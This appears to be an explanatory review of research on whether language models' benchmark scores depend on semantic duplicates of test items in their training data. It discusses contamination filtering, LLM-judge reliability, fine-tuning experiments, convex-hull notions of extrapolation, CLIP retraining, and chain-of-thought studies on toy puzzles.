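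Olmo 3's developers had tried to remove benchmark items from the data by searching for shared sequences of 13 tokens. Spiesberger and colleagues surveyed nine model releases and found that every filtering method the developers named matches strings, though Gemini 2.5's developers also mention a semantic filter without giving details. String matching can't find most of the duplicates in this study. In 63.2% of the CodeForces pairs and 42.9% of the MBPP pairs, the two problems had different statements but the same algorithm. Even near-verbatim restatements got past the filters and made up 15.3% of the CodeForces pairs.

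### How reliable is the judge?

Spiesberger and colleagues compared the judge's verdicts with human labels, running it ten times on each pair. On CodeForces, the judge accepted all the pairs that people had labelled exact or equivalent. It missed 30.4% of the pairs in which the test problem was a special case of the corpus problem. It also wrongly accepted 4.3% of the pairs in which the corpus problem covered only part of the test problem. On MBPP, it missed 3.5% of the equivalent pairs and 16.5% of the special cases, and wrongly accepted 5.5% of the partial matches and 4.5% of the unrelated pairs.

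They conclude that these errors make their estimates too low. This may not hold for the share of problems with at least one duplicate, because false acceptances add up over many candidates. If the judge had a 1% chance of wrongly accepting each of 100 candidates per problem, $1-0.99^{100}\approx63\%$ of problems would get at least one false duplicate. In the CodeForces check, the judge accepted none of the 46 pairs that people had labelled unrelated or only related, but by the rule of three, its error rate could still be as high as about 6.5%. There were only 1,150 confirmed CodeForces pairs, about 2.5 per problem, so even a low error rate could account for many of them.

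The MBPP result is safer than the CodeForces one, because the nearest text was already a duplicate for 90% of MBPP problems, compared with 28% of CodeForces problems. Random errors also can't explain why the share of accepted pairs rose from under 1% at cosine similarities below 0.35 to 60–85% above 0.8.

The judge's criterion for CodeForces was also looser than the definition. Under the final prompt, a corpus problem met the criterion if it gave "significant algorithmic insight required to solve a major part" of the test problem, even if it was not enough to solve it.

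A duplicate of a problem may also come with a bad solution. One CodeForces problem involves strings of up to 200,000 letters, and the solution in the training data is far too slow because it checks every substring, about 20 billion for the longest strings. An MBPP exercise on the volume of a sphere was matched with a C function that makes the volume a quarter too small, because C rounds `4/3` down to 1. A model could learn the tasks from these texts, but not working solutions.

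### Do duplicates raise scores?

To measure the effect of duplicates, Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of half of a benchmark's items. They tested it on those items (the "seen" half), on the other half ("unseen") and on a related benchmark as a control. Besides MBPP, they used murder mysteries from MuSR, a set of stories generated from logic trees, and ZebraLogic, a set of logic grid puzzles. The table shows accuracy in percent:

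| Benchmark and fine-tuning data | Seen half | Unseen half | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| **MuSR** (control: True Detective) | | | |
| No fine-tuning | – | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| Exact copies | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| Same logic, new story | 85.8 | 86.2 | 29.3 |
| Similar items, not duplicates | – | 68.6 | 25.1 |
| **ZebraLogic** (control: ARC-Challenge) | | | |
| No fine-tuning | – | 36.9 | 50.1 |
| Exact copies | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
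| Paraphrases | 39.2 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| Similar items, not duplicates | – | 22.9 | – |
| **MBPP** (control: HumanEval) | | | |
| No fine-tuning | – | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| Exact copies | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| New Python solutions | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |
| Similar items, not duplicates | – | 48.8 | 53.1 |

The most informative result is the 20-point gain on MuSR's unseen half. The fine-tuning data contained no duplicates of these mysteries, yet the model improved on them as much as on those whose duplicates it had trained on. It had practised on 125 mysteries from the same generator, but a tester who searched the fine-tuning data for items with the same solution would correctly find none and might credit the model with solving a new kind of problem. A claim that the model can handle a new kind of task requires evidence that it had no training on that kind of task.

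This experiment doesn't show whether the fine-tuning mysteries had to duplicate test items. Fine-tuning the model on freshly generated mysteries that match no test item would be a useful comparison. The equal scores on the two halves suggest that these mysteries would work about as well as the duplicates.

Exact copies don't always help much with unseen items. On MBPP, they raised accuracy by 16.6 points on the seen half but by only 2.4 on the unseen half. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* reports a similar result for small models (up to 344 million parameters) pretrained on web text containing copies of the MATH test set. The paper attributes the gains to superficial memorisation.

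Spiesberger and colleagues call a gain *shallow generalisation* if it extends to unseen items of the same benchmark but not to related benchmarks. Their evidence that gains don't extend to related benchmarks is weak. Olmo 3 scores close to chance on True Detective, the control for MuSR, so that benchmark may be too hard to show a modest improvement. ARC-Challenge consists of school science questions, which have little to do with ZebraLogic's grid puzzles, and the semantic duplicates of ZebraLogic produced almost no gain that could have transferred. Many of the "unseen" ZebraLogic puzzles also weren't new to the model, because Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of the benchmark. The paper also gives a figure of 70%, which seems to apply only to grids of 4×4 or larger.

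HumanEval, another set of Python exercises, is the best-matched control, and the gain did transfer to it. Training on semantic duplicates of MBPP raised Olmo 3's HumanEval score by 11.7 points, more than the 7.2-point gain on the unseen half of MBPP. One possible reason is that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the new solutions, with a comment above every line of code. Olmo 3 may have learned a better way to write programs in general, in which case the gain had little to do with duplication.

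### Duplicates at a realistic rate

The experiments above used far more duplicates than a model would normally get. To estimate a realistic rate, Spiesberger and colleagues noted that for a typical MBPP problem, 40% of the nearest 0.1% of texts were duplicates, or about 4 in every 10,000 training examples. They then took 10,000 ordinary examples, replaced 500 with duplicates of 125 MuSR mysteries (four for each), and fine-tuned three models on the resulting set.

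After ten passes through the data, the run with duplicates had higher accuracy on unseen mysteries than the run without them, by 11.4 percentage points for Olmo 3 7B, 9.9 for Qwen3 8B and 11.4 for Qwen3.5 9B. The Olmo result is the least secure, since there was no gain after five passes and about half of the later gap came from the run without duplicates getting worse. The rate of duplicates is also realistic only for benchmarks like MBPP, whose exercises are so basic that many people have written similar ones. Spiesberger and colleagues found far fewer duplicates for CodeForces and none for MuSR.

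Finding no MuSR duplicates is strong evidence of their absence only in the post-training data, which was searched in full. By the miss-probability formula, a 1% sample of the pretraining corpus would miss all of 300 duplicates 5% of the time, so the corpus could still contain about that many of any given mystery. If the judge also missed 30% of the duplicates it read, as it did with the special cases in CodeForces, the limit would be about 430. The true number is probably much lower, because nobody is likely to write a mystery with the same logic tree by chance, but this inference is based on how people write mysteries rather than on the sample.

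Spiesberger and colleagues think other developers' corpora may contain more duplicates than Olmo 3's, since many developers now deliberately generate rephrased text. They also caution that they updated only a small set of added parameters in the main experiments, and that effects in a full pretraining run may differ.

### What the similar items imply about distance

Fine-tuning on items that were close in embedding space but weren't duplicates didn't clearly improve scores on MuSR or MBPP, and it lowered the ZebraLogic score by 14 points. A short distance is therefore poor evidence that the training data helped the model with a prompt. A long distance doesn't rule out help either, because the training data may contain a problem on a different subject with the same solution. Distance is more useful for choosing which texts to read. Even among pairs with a similarity above 0.8, 15% to 40% weren't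 duplicates.

The comparison somewhat favours the duplicates of MuSR over the similar items, though. The similar items came from Olmo 3's own training data, so the model may already have learned what it could from them. The duplicates also came with worked solutions from a stronger model, while the similar items apparently kept their original answers. To separate these effects, one could have the stronger model write new solutions for both sets.

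### Does it matter if the task was in the training data?

Spiesberger and colleagues discuss an objection to their project, which is that developers may not need models that generalise far if they can bring every common task into the training distribution. For example, someone who wants a list sorted has no reason to mind that the model has trained on a thousand sorting functions. The researchers accept this aim as legitimate but want developers to be open about it, and they doubt that even perfect performance on familiar tasks would be equivalent to out-of-distribution generalisation.

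The objection is sound if the score is used to predict performance on the same sort of work. A high MBPP score is good evidence that a model can write short Python functions, whether or not it trained on similar ones. The problem arises when people treat the score as evidence about tasks that no developer has put into the corpus. Spiesberger and colleagues also warn against using their results to dismiss benchmark progress, because their findings imply that the gains are partly shallow, not illusory.

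### Why being outside the convex hull proves little

Some researchers define novelty geometrically. They say a model *interpolates* when a new item lies inside the *convex hull* of its training data and *extrapolates* when it lies outside. The convex hull of a set of points contains every weighted average of them. On a flat surface, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points.

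Extrapolation in this sense is too common to be evidence of anything unusual. Suppose all the training points lie on a circle. Their hull is a polygon, so any new point on the circle is outside it, no matter how many training points there are or how close the nearest one is. The same is true of embeddings scaled to length 1, which lie on a sphere, so a hull test on them would flag every text whose vector doesn't exactly match a corpus text's.

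The problem is nearly as bad without this scaling. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, cite a theorem about points spread evenly through a ball in $d$ dimensions. For large $d$, a new point from the same distribution almost certainly falls outside the hull unless the number of training points exceeds about

$$\frac{2^{d/2}}{d}$$

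For 100 dimensions, this is about 11 trillion. The 3.5 billion segments of the Deduplicated Pile would be enough for only about 75 dimensions, and embeddings often have hundreds or thousands. Balestriero and colleagues also tested real images, using 30 of the 512 features that a trained network computes. Only 1% of ImageNet's test pictures fell inside the hull of the training pictures, although both came from the same collection.

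Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, objects that the space that matters has far fewer dimensions. He compressed the last layer of features in several networks and found most test items inside the hull. But he also concludes that being inside the hull isn't the relevant criterion. For example, the hull includes the empty space between two clusters of training texts.

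### Removing similar data and retraining

A search can find similar training data, but it can't determine whether the model's performance depends on that data. A more direct test is to remove the data and train the model again. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) applies this test to CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions. CLIP is good at recognising the drawings in ImageNet-Sketch. Researchers treat this test set as out-of-distribution because ImageNet consists mostly of photographs, but CLIP's training data came from LAION-400M, about 400 million captioned web images that include plenty of drawings. LAION-400M contains near-duplicates of 3.1% of the test sketches, compared with 0.04% for ImageNet's training set.

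The researchers first found that CLIP's accuracy on the sketches correlated strongly with their similarity to the training data. It recognised 35% of the sketches with no close match and up to 69% of those with near-duplicates. They then measured how close each sketch was to its nearest ImageNet training picture and deleted every LAION image that was closer to the sketch than that. This removed 8.3 million of about 201 million training images. After retraining, accuracy on the sketches fell only from 50.21% to 44.78%. A model trained on ImageNet alone, with the same accuracy on ordinary photographs, would be expected to recognise about 14%.

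The closest images therefore explain only a small part of CLIP's advantage. The effect would have looked larger from the correlation alone, perhaps because sketches of common objects are both easier to recognise and more likely to have close matches. This is good evidence that CLIP can perform well without training on close matches to the test images, but not that it can do so without training on sketches. If a test item was a sketch of a dog, the researchers deleted similar dog sketches but kept sketches of cats. They also matched only the distance from each test item to its nearest training image, so LAION may still have had thousands of sketches just beyond the cut-off where ImageNet had one.

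Mayilvahanan and colleagues say that they didn't measure true out-of-distribution performance. To do that, they would have had to remove every sketch, and it isn't clear whether a tattoo or a small drawing on a mug in a photograph counts as one. The same difficulty arises with text. Before deleting all murder mysteries from a corpus, someone has to decide whether to also delete court reports and party games.

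### Training on a fully known corpus

Researchers don't have to search for similar items if they make the whole corpus themselves. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on letter-string puzzles. One operation shifts each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, which gives PPLEA. Each puzzle applied two operations in a row, and the model had to write the intermediate string before the answer. Such written steps are called a *chain of thought*.

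The models got the whole chain right 100% of the time on combinations of operations that were in the training data. When the training data included every combination except moving the first letter twice, they got that combination right 0.01% of the time. They had trained on moving the first letter as a first step and as a second step, but only in combination with other operations. They wrote the correct intermediate string, then apparently continued with the wrong operation. Here the experimenters know that the training data contained no item of the tested kind, which no search of a web corpus could establish.

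Some of the other failures are less informative. In one condition, the models had never trained on one of the operations. A model trained from scratch can't learn what an operation does without examples of it, so its score of 0% doesn't measure its reasoning. In another, the models trained on one order of the two operations and were tested on the reverse order. They scored 0% on the whole chain but 100% on the answer, because both orders give the same result (APPLE becomes CCYRN either way). The models had evidently used the order from training, so the steps they wrote were wrong for the question. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell makes the related point that current reasoning models are more accurate on reasoning tasks, but the text of their reasoning isn't necessarily faithful to what happens inside them.

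Zhao and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning works on or near the training distribution and is fragile beyond it. They support this with a bound on a model's average error on test data:

$$R_{\text{test}}\le \hat R_{\text{train}}+2B\,\Delta+B\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Here $\hat R_{\text{train}}$ is the average error on $n$ training examples, $B$ is the largest possible error on one item, and $1-\delta$ is the probability that the bound holds. $\Delta$ measures how much the training and test distributions differ, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they have nothing in common. The bound guarantees a low error when $\Delta$ is small. At $\Delta=1$, the bound is larger than $2B$, so any model satisfies it. A large $\Delta$ therefore doesn't imply a high error. The network that Reizinger and colleagues trained on a's and b's, for instance, often followed its rule even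 after zero-probability prompts.

The blogger Sean Goedecke doubts that such a toy example supports broad conclusions about reasoning models, partly because reasoning probably requires language. Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned two larger models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 14B, on their puzzles and found similar trends. This addresses the objection about size but not the one about language, since the puzzles are still strings of letters. Using these models also loses the main advantage of the design, because nobody outside the companies knows what their pretraining data contained. Their answers were random before fine-tuning, but that may only mean that they hadn't learned what the puzzle's labels stood for. Moving letters 13 places is an old way of hiding spoilers on the internet, so both models' pretraining data could well have included it.

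When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models trained on the puzzles with examples of a missing combination, a share of about 0.015% was generally enough for quick improvement. If a similar share were enough in pretraining, a random sample of 10,000 segments from a corpus with that share would contain 1.5 relevant segments on average, and 22% of such samples would contain none.
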